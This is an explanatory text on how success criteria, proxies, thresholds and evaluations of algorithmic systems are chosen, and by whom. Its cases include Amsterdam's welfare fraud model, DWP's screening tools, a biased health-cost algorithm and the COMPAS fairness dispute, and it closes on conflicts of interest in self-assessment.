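# Who defines and monitors success for an algorithmic system

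## The decisions that make up an evaluation, and who can take them

An algorithmic system is software that scores, ranks, decides or generates, together with the people and procedures that use its output. Hospitals use such systems to choose patients for extra care, employers to sort job applications, courts to estimate who will reoffend, and welfare offices to pick claims for checking. The term also covers the general-purpose models behind chatbots. Before the people who buy, regulate or live under a system can know whether it works, somebody has to decide what it is for, what to measure and what score is good enough. Those choices make up a success criterion. Once testing starts, somebody also has to decide whose data to use and who can see the results. One organisation can make all of these choices or leave some to others, and who makes them can affect whether the system is judged a success.

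### The parties

The developer builds the system and knows the training data, the versions that failed and the weak spots its engineers found. It wants customers, and it can use contracts and access rights to limit what anyone else examines. The deployer uses the system on real cases, so it has data on outcomes that the developer often lacks. A welfare agency, for example, knows what its officers found when they checked a flagged claim. The deployer wants savings and decisions it can defend, and it can switch the system off.

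Public authorities (legislatures, regulators, courts, state auditors) can set requirements and compel disclosure, though they may know little about a particular system until something goes wrong. An outside evaluator brings method and experience of other systems, but it sees only what others let it see. It also needs an income, a reputation and usually access again the following year. Affected people know how a check affects a household waiting for rent money, and they know facts about their own cases that are not in any file. They want the right payment on time, but they have almost no formal control. One body can also hold several roles. A city that builds its own fraud model, for example, is developer, deployer and public authority at once.

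People's roles seem to shape which criteria of success they consider. Andrews (2026), in *Whose Success Counts?*, asked 121 practitioners of public policy how often they consider each of thirty criteria. Among people who design policies, 59% of weighted concerns were about the programme itself, and meeting predefined goals ranked highest. Among civic advocates the share was 15%, and more than half of their concerns were about how the process ran and whether the people involved were satisfied. The respondents were Andrews's former students and the subject was policy in general, so these figures are a rough guide. It is also risky to guess what another party thinks. In the study behind the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, people who receive no benefits overestimated how much recipients trust AI in welfare decisions, even when the researchers rewarded realistic guesses.

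### Nine decisions

Suppose a city buys a tool that flags benefit claims for fraud checks. The city receives 10,000 claims a year, and 600 of them contain fraud or a mistake that changes the payment. Before the tool, caseworkers picked 1,000 claims to check and found 200 wrong ones. The tool also flags 1,000, and officers find 300 wrong ones. Evaluating the tool requires decisions about nine things: the purpose, the measure, the comparison, the threshold, the test data, who runs the test, how to interpret the result, what to publish and what to do next.

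The purpose is mainly the agency's decision because the agency writes the tender, although a vendor with a finished product narrows the options. The purpose might be to recover money, to spare honest people a check or to pay everyone the right amount. Amsterdam faced this choice with Smart Check, a model it began designing in 2019 to screen welfare applications. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by investigative journalists, the city wanted fewer investigations and a higher share of them ending in rejection. It also wanted to avoid bias and to outperform its own caseworkers. In the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, asked why it did not instead build an algorithm to find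 people who are entitled to assistance but never apply.

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) estimated that in 2025–26 claimants received £3.7 billion less than they were eligible for because of their own errors, and that it overpaid £6.8 billion because of fraud (National Audit Office, *Report on Accounts*, 2026). If a tool's purpose is to catch fraud, finding those underpayments does not count towards its success.

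The measure needs a definition of a "wrong" claim. An officer's finding is the usual proxy for actual fraud. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), an assessment of a model that screens requests for early benefit payments, counts a flag as correct if an officer then refuses the payment. The blame for an error can also be disputed. When claimants misreport income from other benefits, DWP sometimes classes the overpayment as their mistake. The head of the National Audit Office argues that it should be classed as official error, because DWP already has that income in its own records.

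Fairness also needs a measure, and two reasonable measures give opposite results for Amsterdam's first model. Of the Dutch applicants it flagged, 39.6% did not warrant investigation, compared with 33.3% of the non-Dutch applicants it flagged, which makes the model look harsher on the Dutch. The second measure, the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, was higher for the non-Dutch (17.7%) than for the Dutch (13.7%). Lighthouse Reports found that the city adopted the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

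The vendor in the invented city would like to compare its tool with random selection. Random checks would find 60 wrong claims per 1,000, so the tool does five times better than chance, but only one and a half times better than the caseworkers. DWP chose to compare its model with a random control group and reported that the model was about three times as effective. That is good evidence that the model picks up something, but it doesn't show whether an experienced officer or a simple rule would do as well. Amsterdam did test its caseworkers, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, while the first model was biased against men and non-Dutch nationals. It is less clear whether that comparison continued in the live pilot of 2023. The Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing the same applications alongside the model, whereas Lighthouse Reports writes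 that the model fully replaced the old screening, which ended the comparison.

"Threshold" covers two settings. One is the score at which the software flags a claim, which was 0.56 for Smart Check. Lowering this score catches more fraud but also inconveniences more honest claimants. Developers often set it, and deployers can usually change it. The other is the level of performance the whole system must reach to pass. DWP treats a difference between groups as notable only if one group's rate is below 0.80 times or above 1.25 times the other's. Pass marks are choices even in a settled field like financial audit. In July 2026 the UK's Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office, qualified DWP's accounts over fraud and error for the 38th year running, using a benchmark of 1% of spending. The audit report says that getting below 1% is unfeasible under the benefits system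 Parliament has approved, and that a higher benchmark is under consideration. Although this example concerns accounts rather than an algorithm, a new benchmark could likewise turn a fail into a pass without any change in payments.

Then someone picks the test data. The vendor may have only another city's claims, and the agency has its own past investigations, which caseworkers selected because they looked suspicious. More than half of Smart Check's training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the real population. Results on selected or early cases may not hold once the system is in use. DWP rolled out a housing benefit tool after a pilot in which 64% of the flagged cases were wrong. In use, the figure was 37%, then 34%, then 37% (The Guardian, *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error*, 2024). Missing data also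 limit what an evaluation can test. DWP analyses a characteristic only if at least 70% of the relevant claimants have supplied it. For its advances model, age was the only legally protected characteristic that qualified, so the assessment has no results for race, sex or disability.

Whoever runs the test makes many small choices that outsiders rarely see. Data protection law stopped Amsterdam from handing over individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and sent back totals. Lighthouse Reports acknowledged that this arrangement required some trust, and that the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

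Organisations disagree about how to interpret the advances model's results. The model referred non-UK nationals' requests to officers more often than UK nationals' requests, yet officers refused the referred requests at about the same rate in both groups. DWP read its results as raising "minimal concerns of discrimination" and as a reason to retrain the model. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group that drew on internal documents, described "consistent, statistically significant bias" in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which watches over the rights of EU citizens in the UK, took no further action after satisfying itself that nationality is not a risk factor in the model (*DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026). All three can have their facts right, because a model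 that leaves nationality out can still flag one nationality more often if other inputs vary with nationality.

What is published about an evaluation determines who can challenge it. Some of the information that reassured the IMA is classified, so outsiders cannot assess it. Amsterdam disclosed several versions of its model when journalists filed a records request. In the invented city, the vendor's contract might forbid the agency from releasing any error rates.

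The last decision is what to do about the result. Smart Check's pilot flagged more people than intended and did no better than caseworkers at picking the right ones. It also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, the reverse of the first model's bias. The project manager wanted about twelve more months of testing, but the city official in charge of social affairs stopped the pilot in November 2023. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, told the Pulitzer Center reporters that stopping was also a decision to go back to a process with its own biases. DWP also found disparities between groups but kept its model running.

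### One tool, several verdicts

In the invented case, the vendor won the contract with a pilot in which 60% of flags were right. The licence costs the city €150,000 a year. Each check costs another €200 and delays payment by three weeks, and each corrected claim saves €1,000. The tool flags 400 of the 2,000 claims filed by foreign nationals and 600 of the 8,000 filed by citizens. In both groups, 30% of the flags are right.

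| Party | Grounds for calling the tool a success | Grounds for calling it a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | 30% of flags are right, against 6% for random picks | 60% were right in the pilot |
| Agency | 300 wrong claims found, against 200 before, for the same number of checks | The city spends €350,000 to save €300,000 |
| Auditor | A flag is right equally often for citizens and foreign nationals | The tool wrongly flags 14% of foreign nationals' claims and 5.25% of citizens' |
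| Claimant | Checks fall on 700 honest people, down from 800 | Seven in ten people checked did nothing wrong and waited three weeks |

Every entry is correct. The vendor could also advertise 90% accuracy, since the tool sorts 9,000 of the 10,000 claims correctly, even though a tool that flagged no claims would score 94%.

People also disagree about the housing benefit tool. About two-thirds of its flags fell on legitimate claims, and DWP spent some £4.4 million on checks that saved nothing. But in 2021–22 each pound spent on full reviews brought back £2.71, The Guardian reported. More calculation will not settle whether the tool is good. Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems*, argue that some criteria cannot be satisfied together, and that people with different stakes should negotiate the choice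 between them rather than leave it to technical staff. Amsterdam partly did this. Its Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and advocates, persuaded the city to drop some variables. The Council then called for an end to the project, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that the method was disproportionate, but the city went ahead with the pilot.

### Evaluation, audit and monitoring

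*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" broadly, for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation running it. It distinguishes evaluation from verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true. An audit examines a system or organisation against stated criteria and ends in a reported finding. Monitoring repeats a measurement while the system is in use.

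In the city, the vendor's trial on last year's claims is an evaluation. An audit is when an examiner checks the tool against the tender and discrimination law and signs a conclusion, and monitoring is a monthly count of how many flags proved right. An audit relies on criteria that someone has already written, so a tool can meet a weak specification and still serve the city badly. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, recommends that auditors also ask whether a system is fit for its purpose in the setting where people will use it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks if the model, the software around it or its users' behaviour changes.

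### First, second and third parties

First-party evaluation is done by the developer or deployer, second-party evaluation by a contractor or customer with a stake in the system, and third-party evaluation by an outsider with no stake in it. The city is a second party when it tests the vendor's product before buying it, and a first party when it assesses the tool it uses on its own claimants. NTIA notes that organisations assessing themselves have better access to the relevant material and, for now, more mature methods, while outsiders have more credibility and may be stricter.

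Sources differ on which of these labels fits a consultant whom the vendor pays but guarantees full freedom to publish. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, would call the consultant a second party, since they require that a third party have no contract with the developer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts auditors hired by the audited organisation in a separate class, "external". *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) defines a second party as another team in the same organisation, a related organisation or a customer, so an independent consultant would be a third party. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, applies "third-party" to assessors whom the developers engage. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, acknowledge that usage is unsettled here and advise looking at the actual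 arrangements.

That is sound advice. The consultant has a stake, because the vendor pays this fee and may pay the next, so it belongs with the second parties. The publishing clause still matters. Raji and colleagues cite the consultancy ORCAA's audit of the hiring software company HireVue, where HireVue mediated publication and conflicting accounts followed. Under a clause like this one, the vendor no longer decides on publication, but it can still choose the consultant, define the purpose, supply the data and set the date. A reader would learn more from a list of who took each of the nine decisions than from the label "third-party" on the cover.

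The city of Amsterdam took almost every one of these decisions for Smart Check, and DWP did the same for the advances model. Amsterdam stopped and DWP carried on, so control over the decisions does not determine the result. Who should take each decision, given what each party knows and wants? What goes wrong when one party takes most of them and stands to gain from the result?

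## Defining success: goals, proxies and thresholds

People usually settle the purpose, the measure and the threshold early, often before anyone has trained a model, and those who later test the system tend to take them as given. Several of the best-known disputes about algorithmic systems stem from choices made at that stage without much discussion.

### From an aim to a number

Data scientists use the term "problem formulation" for the early work of turning an aim into a quantity that software can predict. An employer might want to hire good sales staff, but no dataset directly records who is good. Sales figures are easier to find, so the employer settles for predicting those.

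Passi and Barocas (2019) followed one such project in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*. One of them worked for six months in 2017 as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, collects the details of people who need a car loan but have poor credit, and sells those details to car dealers as "leads". The project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

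Staff had different ideas of quality. Some looked at a person's salary, while others asked whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They did agree that a good lead brings the dealer business, and from there the definition moved in steps:

1. A good lead is someone the dealer can finance. This settled that a loan was what counted.
2. Dealers have different lending rules, so a good lead for a dealer is someone that particular dealer would approve. The task became matching people to dealers, with each dealer's past decisions as the standard.
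3. Few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved. The team switched to credit scores, which weigh heavily in those decisions, and so applied one standard to every dealer.
4. CarCorp had only rough score ranges, for about a tenth of its leads, and its suppliers drew the ranges differently. Business analysts believed that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances, so a good lead became a person with a score above 500.

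The project then failed. Near the cut-off, the models did little better than chance, and the team decided against buying more data without knowing whether it would help. Had the project worked, the cut-off might have kept a person with a score of 480 from ever reaching a dealer, even if some dealers had lent to such people before, whereas matching would have given almost everyone some chance. But matching would have copied any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions, and Passi and Barocas do not declare either version fairer. The staff did not explicitly debate which was fairer, and went by what data they had and what more would cost. This is one project at one company, and the researchers picked it because the work of formulation was especially visible there, though they report seeing much the same in others.

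The gap between "quality" and "a score above 500" is a problem of construct validity, or how well a measure captures what it is supposed to measure. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) applied this idea from the social sciences to algorithmic systems in *Measurement and Fairness*. A construct, such as need for care or risk of reoffending, cannot be observed directly. Whoever measures it has to assume a link to something observable, and that assumption can be wrong.

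Jacobs and Wallach first ask whether a measure is reliable, meaning that it gives similar results when nothing relevant has changed. One model of teacher effectiveness gave an experienced New York teacher 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. They then divide validity into seven aspects.

| Aspect | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the scores look plausible? | A teacher's jump from 6 to 96 does not |
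| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Arrests leave out crimes that never lead to an arrest |
| Convergent | Does it agree with established measures of the same thing? | A teacher with excellent reviews from her principal and colleagues got a low score |
| Discriminant | Does it pick up some other construct by accident? | A person's health costs also reflect their access to care |
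| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that its makers did not build in? | A measure of height should give some idea of weight |
| Hypothesis | Do well-supported findings still hold when researchers use it? | Income alone misclassifies wealthy students, who earn little but tend to be healthy |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the scores? | Teachers "teach to the test", a case of Goodhart's law |

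Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, so a measure can do well on some of these questions and badly on others.

### Predicting cost in place of need

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to rank patients for them. By industry estimates, such tools cover about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used product. They had access to the model's inputs, its scores, the quantity it predicted and the patients' later health records, which outsiders rarely get.

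"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The model used one year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's care costs for the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for its care management programme and asked doctors to consider enrolling anyone above the 55th percentile.

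The algorithm predicted cost well. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But near the cut-off for automatic identification, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The health system spent $1,801 less a year on a Black patient than on a White patient with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues consider other explanations, including transport, work and child care, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Whatever the reasons, even a model that predicted cost perfectly would have ranked Black patients too low on need.

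The researchers then trained three models of their own on the hospital's data. The models differed only in their target, the quantity each one predicted.

| Target | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients as a share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
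| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the top group, to 26.7%, but made the model somewhat less accurate at predicting spending. The study's best-known figure, a rise in the Black share from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which would not be available to a model in advance, so 26.7% is probably a better guide to what a new target could achieve.

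Doctors could have corrected the ranking, but they did so only slightly. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked the same number of patients at random from each band of scores.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own records and got the same result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. When the researchers and the company switched to a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. These results are based on past data and show who would have moved up the list. The company had not yet put a new version into use.

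Cost was a reasonable choice, because health systems run these programmes partly to save money. The Society of Actuaries also used cost prediction as its yardstick when it compared the ten most widely used algorithms. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have cleared the model, because cost is reliable and well measured. That is true if the check compares predicted with actual costs, as the actuaries did. But the predictive check that Jacobs and Wallach recommend uses facts outside the model, and Obermeyer and colleagues found the error by comparing scores with health, separately for each race. The result of a validity check therefore depends on what someone chooses to check the model against.

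### COMPAS and two measures of fairness

In the health case, most people who saw the figures would accept that the model should have tracked illness more closely. The COMPAS dispute is harder to settle because each side had a reasonable measure and the two measures conflict.

The COMPAS tool scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters at the investigative newsroom ProPublica obtained two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, where officials use them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The reporters matched the scores with criminal records, counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and treated scores of 5 and above as higher risk.

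| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Of those rated higher risk, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |
| Of those who did not reoffend, share rated higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who reoffended, share rated low risk | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica concluded from the last two rows that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, "unequivocally" rejected that conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*. It relied on the second row, which showed that a higher-risk rating meant roughly the same thing whatever the defendant's race.

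ProPublica and Northpointe also disputed the statistics. In its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, ProPublica conceded that the data for four of 10,985 defendants contained overlapping time periods, but said that excluding those defendants would not change the results. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, later reported an important error in ProPublica’s data on reoffending within two years. The percentages above may therefore be inaccurate, but correcting the data would not have settled the dispute.

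Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained why with an identity that holds for any tool that sorts people into high and low risk:

FPR = [p/(1−p)] × [(1−PPV)/PPV] × (1−FNR)

- **p** is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- **PPV**, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend.
- **FNR**, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels low risk.
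- **FPR**, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend whom the tool labels high risk.

In a group of 1,000 people with a base rate of 0.5, a tool with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 catches 300 of the 500 people who reoffend. Since 60% of its flags are right, those 300 correct flags come with 200 wrong ones. The tool therefore wrongly flags 200 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 40%. In a group of 1,000 people with a base rate of 0.3, the same tool catches 180 of the 300 reoffenders and wrongly flags 120 of the 700 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 17%.

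A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet people who would not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged in the group with the higher base rate (40% against 17%). The developer could raise the 17% to 40% by wrongly flagging 280 people in the group with the lower base rate instead of 120, but then only 39% of flags in that group would be correct. As long as base rates differ and the tool makes some false positives, no adjustment can equalise all three rates. Amsterdam faced the same kind of choice when it chose between two fairness measures for its welfare model.

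Which rate matters more depends partly on what officials do with the label. Chouldechova considers a simple rule under which a high-risk label adds a fixed penalty. Among people who would not reoffend, the gap between the groups' average penalties is the added penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a label added 100 days in custody, then by ProPublica's figures, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about 21 days more on average than White defendants who would not. If the label led to help finding work, a false positive would do much less harm.

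Jacobs and Wallach conclude that ProPublica and Northpointe were really arguing about values. A judge has reason to want a score that means the same for everyone, while a defendant who will not reoffend has reason to want the same chance as anyone else of avoiding a wrong label. It is mathematically impossible to satisfy both, but that does not settle who should give way. Jacobs and Wallach add that a debate conducted in terms of error rates is hard to follow for the people with the most at stake.

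Both sides also counted arrests as reoffending, but police miss some people who commit crimes and arrest some who haven't. If officers watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, part of the gap between 51% and 39% reflects policing. Passi and Barocas point out that when the same faulty labels are used for both training and testing, the test cannot reveal the model's mistakes. All four rows of the COMPAS table have this weakness.

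### Who draws the line

A score becomes a decision only when someone sets a threshold. Critics of ProPublica argued that it should have counted only scores above 7 as high risk. Chouldechova found that error rates were still highly imbalanced at that cut-off. She also noted that the cut-off fits poorly with estimates of how serious the two kinds of error are. Where officials consider missing a reoffender worse than flagging someone wrongly, those estimates treat it as 2.6 to more than 15 times as serious.

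If a miss is *r* times as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to set the threshold at 1/(1+*r*) and flag anyone whose risk is above it. A ratio of 2.6 gives a threshold of 28%, and a ratio of 15 gives about 6%. A statistician can calculate the threshold but cannot supply the ratio, which is a judgement about how bad it is for one person to spend weeks in jail compared with another person being burgled.

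For the most capable general AI models, the developer usually makes that judgement itself. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published safety frameworks. A typical framework names dangerous abilities, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, and describes the level of ability at which the company will add safeguards or hold back a release. The company then judges whether its model has reached that level. Nobody can test for the disaster itself, so the company needs a proxy, such as a set of expert questions or a simulated attack, which again raises questions about construct validity. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, argues that evaluators have given construct validity limited attention.

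A company that writes its own framework therefore chooses the harms, the proxy and the threshold, and also interprets the result. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write that AI companies "set their own rules and grade their own homework". DWP, by contrast, has an auditor that applies a 1% benchmark DWP did not choose.

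Kalkar and colleagues' main complaint is about which harms the rules cover. They argue that developers have built the agenda around catastrophe, which puts harms that are already common in second place. They cite, for example, a draft bill that Anthropic suggested to Congress. As they describe it, the government could act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control of a model, with the potential to kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. A tool that wrongly ranked millions of patients would fall outside the draft bill however much total harm it did, because the bill doesn't cover that kind of harm. Several American laws and bills on outside checks have a similar focus. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to look also at reliability, accessibility, effects on work and services, and who gets the benefits and the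 burdens, and to judge a model in its setting, since the same model might draft emails in one office and screen job applicants in another.

There are good reasons to put the gravest risks first. Suppose a failure had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing ten million people. It would cause an expected 1,000 deaths a year, more than many everyday harms, although in almost every year nothing would happen. Society can also learn from frequent, limited harms and correct them, as the health researchers and the manufacturer began to do, whereas a large enough disaster leaves no chance to try again. Skilled evaluators are also scarce, and the developer is often the only party that can test a model for dangerous abilities before release, while hospitals and employers are better placed to see how a tool affects patients and applicants.

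Much of the disagreement is over two questions of fact: how likely the catastrophes are, and whether anybody else is dealing with the everyday harms. Estimates of the likelihood vary enormously. The health algorithm suggests that others may be missing everyday harms, since it was in national use, and the industry's own comparison had scored it on cost, before academics with unusual access found the problem. However, Kalkar and colleagues do not show that attention to catastrophe drew money or staff away from everyday harms. They infer the danger mostly from what laws and proposals cover. All four belong to organisations involved in AI evaluation, which could gain work from a wider remit.

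They also concede some ground by proposing that lawmakers decide which systems need an independent check, based partly on the severity and reversibility of harm. That seems right, and it suggests that the two camps agree more about priorities than about who should set them. Someone can believe that evaluators should put biological weapons first and still object to a developer deciding alone how much help with a weapon is too much.

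### Choosing a criterion as an exercise of authority

That objection assumes that choosing a success criterion is more than a technical step. In the argument for this view, set out below, "authority" means the power to settle a matter for other people, with or without the right to do so.

1. An aim such as "help the sickest patients" fits several reasonable criteria.
2. Data and mathematics can rule some of them out, but often leave more than one standing.
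3. The choice among those that remain changes who gets a benefit and who bears a burden.
4. The people whose treatment changes usually have to live with the result.
5. Someone who settles a question of value for others, with effects that they cannot easily escape, exercises authority over them.
6. So whoever chooses the criterion exercises authority, and it is fair to ask who gave them that power and to whom they answer.

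The cases above support the opening premises well. CarCorp's staff went through several defensible definitions of quality. Obermeyer and colleagues found that each of their three models predicted all the outcomes reasonably well, so accuracy alone would not have been enough to choose between them. However, the Black share of the top group ranged from 14.1% to 26.7% depending on the model. Chouldechova's identity proves the second premise for one family of criteria.

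The fourth premise is the most open to challenge. It holds for most of the systems at issue here, since patients and defendants do not choose the software that ranks them. It holds less well for a tool that people can take or leave, so the conclusion is weaker there too. A customer who dislikes a chatbot can use another, and a company that designs its own product does not ordinarily rule anyone. Yet even a chatbot can harm people who were never its customers, such as a stranger who dies in an attack that it made easier.

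Choosing a target can give someone power over others without anyone intending it. *FairTargetSim* (2024) presents a teaching tool that lets users define two hiring targets and compare the resulting models. The paper describes how engineers may take the target as given and work on data quality and accuracy, while the managers who could question it may not understand its consequences or know that there was a choice. A hospital board in that position has let a software supplier make a decision about its patients without realizing it.

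Writing down a goal that everyone already shares, such as not overlooking a hospital's sickest patients, sometimes involves hardly any authority. If people agree on the aim and on what would count as reaching it, the remaining work is for specialists, and a vote would add nothing. Jacobs and Wallach allow for this when they separate disputes about how to measure an agreed idea from disputes about which idea to measure. But agreement on a goal tends to leave much unsettled. Everyone at CarCorp accepted that a good lead brings the dealer business, but that didn't settle whether a person with a score of 480 would ever hear from a dealer. In the health programme, "help the sickest" sat alongside "save money", and the conflict between them became visible only when somebody compared the two targets. A fair test of whether people really share a goal is to show them two or three criteria that fit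 it, with the names or numbers of those who would gain and lose under each, and see whether they still agree.

The other objection is that affected people want different things. A new target for the health programme would move some patients up the list and others off it. A defendant wants a high threshold for detention, while a neighbour who fears a burglary may want a low one. They would not all choose the same criterion, so however they are consulted, the result may only be a more intense dispute. Consultation also takes time, and organised groups are likely to be heard over people who have no organisation.

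These limits on what consultation can achieve do not strengthen the developer's claim to decide alone, because its choice also favours some of these people over others. When people disagree and somebody must still decide, the decision in public life usually goes to a person or body that has to state its reasons, hear objections and face removal or appeal if it decides badly. An elected council or a regulator can sometimes meet these conditions, but a software supplier's product team usually can't, however careful its members are, because the patients and defendants have no way to hold it to account.

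## Why measurement by an interested party may mislead

A product team that picks the success criterion and then runs the test also gains from a good score. In the invented city, the vendor won the contract on the results of its own pilot, and the share of correct flags halved once the system was in use. The vendor may have counted every claim correctly in the pilot, but the city still needs to know how much to rely on a figure from a party that stood to gain from it.

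### Conflict of interest, fraud, error and Goodhart's law

*The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* (Thompson, 2009) defines a conflict of interest as circumstances that people reasonably believe create a substantial risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one. The primary interest is the purpose of the work, such as a patient's welfare or sound research. The secondary interest is typically money, though it can be promotion, recognition or a favour to a friend. Most secondary interests are legitimate. Rules concentrate on money because it is easier to measure and regulate than the others, not because it is more corrupting.

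On this definition, a conflict of interest depends on someone's position rather than their conduct, so the vendor has one from the first day of the pilot, even if it never miscounts a claim. Thompson gives two reasons for not waiting to see whether the interest changed a decision. Inquiring into motives would be intrusive, and it would usually fail because the people affected cannot see the decision-makers' motives and the decision-makers may not fully know their own.

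The philosopher Michael Davis argues that an interest in the outcome does harm by making a person's judgment less reliable. His commentary on an engineering case, *Michael Davis' Commentary on "Taking a Position of Influence"*, describes an engineer who must judge grant proposals that compete with her own. She may favour her own work without knowing it, or she may "bend over backward to be fair" and be too generous to her rivals. Even she cannot tell which has happened, so nobody knows which way to adjust her verdict.

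A conflict of interest may distort a measurement through sincere judgements. Suppose the case notes leave 200 flags unclear, and the vendor's staff, who hope for the contract, decide that most of them were correct. This differs from fraud, in which the vendor reports 600 correct flags knowing that it found 300. It also differs from an honest error, such as an analyst counting some claims twice, which might as easily have lowered the figure.

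Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, describes how a measure loses its value once people treat it as a target. If the city promised its fraud team a bonus for finding something wrong in half of all checks, the team could stop checking complicated claims, look only at the 500 easiest, and find 250 wrong ones. The success rate would rise from 30% to 50%, while the number of wrong claims found would fall from 300 to 250. An auditor with no stake in the result would confirm the 50%, because the team counted honestly and changed only which claims it checked. Independent measurement therefore does not solve this problem, and the city would need a different measure or a second one alongside the first.

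### The argument

The case against relying on a developer's own figure has four premises:

1. The measurer gains if the figure looks good.
2. Producing the figure involves choices that readers cannot see.
3. The measurer's interest tilts those choices, often without any intent to deceive.
4. Readers cannot correct for the tilt.

If all four hold, readers learn less from the figure than they would from one produced by an equally capable measurer with no stake.

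Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) go further in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, arguing that organisations building AI systems "cannot credibly evaluate their own products", just as companies cannot audit their own financial statements. But companies do prepare their own statements, which auditors then check, so the comparison supports adding an outside check on developers' figures more than disregarding them. Most of the paper's authors also have a conflict of interest, because they work at Forum AI, which builds independent evaluations and would gain if the argument were widely accepted. That is a reason to examine their premises, but not to reject them.

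The first two premises are fairly secure, but the other two need evidence. A developer that sells a system benefits from a good score. For the most capable general models, Kalkar and colleagues report that developers largely control what gets assessed, who conducts the tests, what becomes public and how people interpret the results. The amount of hidden choice varies. Thompson points out that the more closely a method follows conventional practice, the less room there is for improper influence. Deciding whether a chatbot's medical advice was "helpful" requires far more judgement than counting how often a program crashes.

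### Whether an interest tilts judgement

In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them, which they call "moral seduction". People who believe instead that such conflicts work through deliberate choice tend to look for dishonest individuals.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested part of this idea on 139 auditors from one of America's four largest accounting firms. Each auditor read five short cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. In one, a company paid $200 million for a failing football team and recorded an asset of $212 million for goodwill, the amount by which a purchase price exceeds the value of what the business owns minus what it owes. Half the auditors read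 that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half read that they were working for an outside investor considering buying in. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, and those working for the investor 21%. The auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but not by a statistically significant amount.

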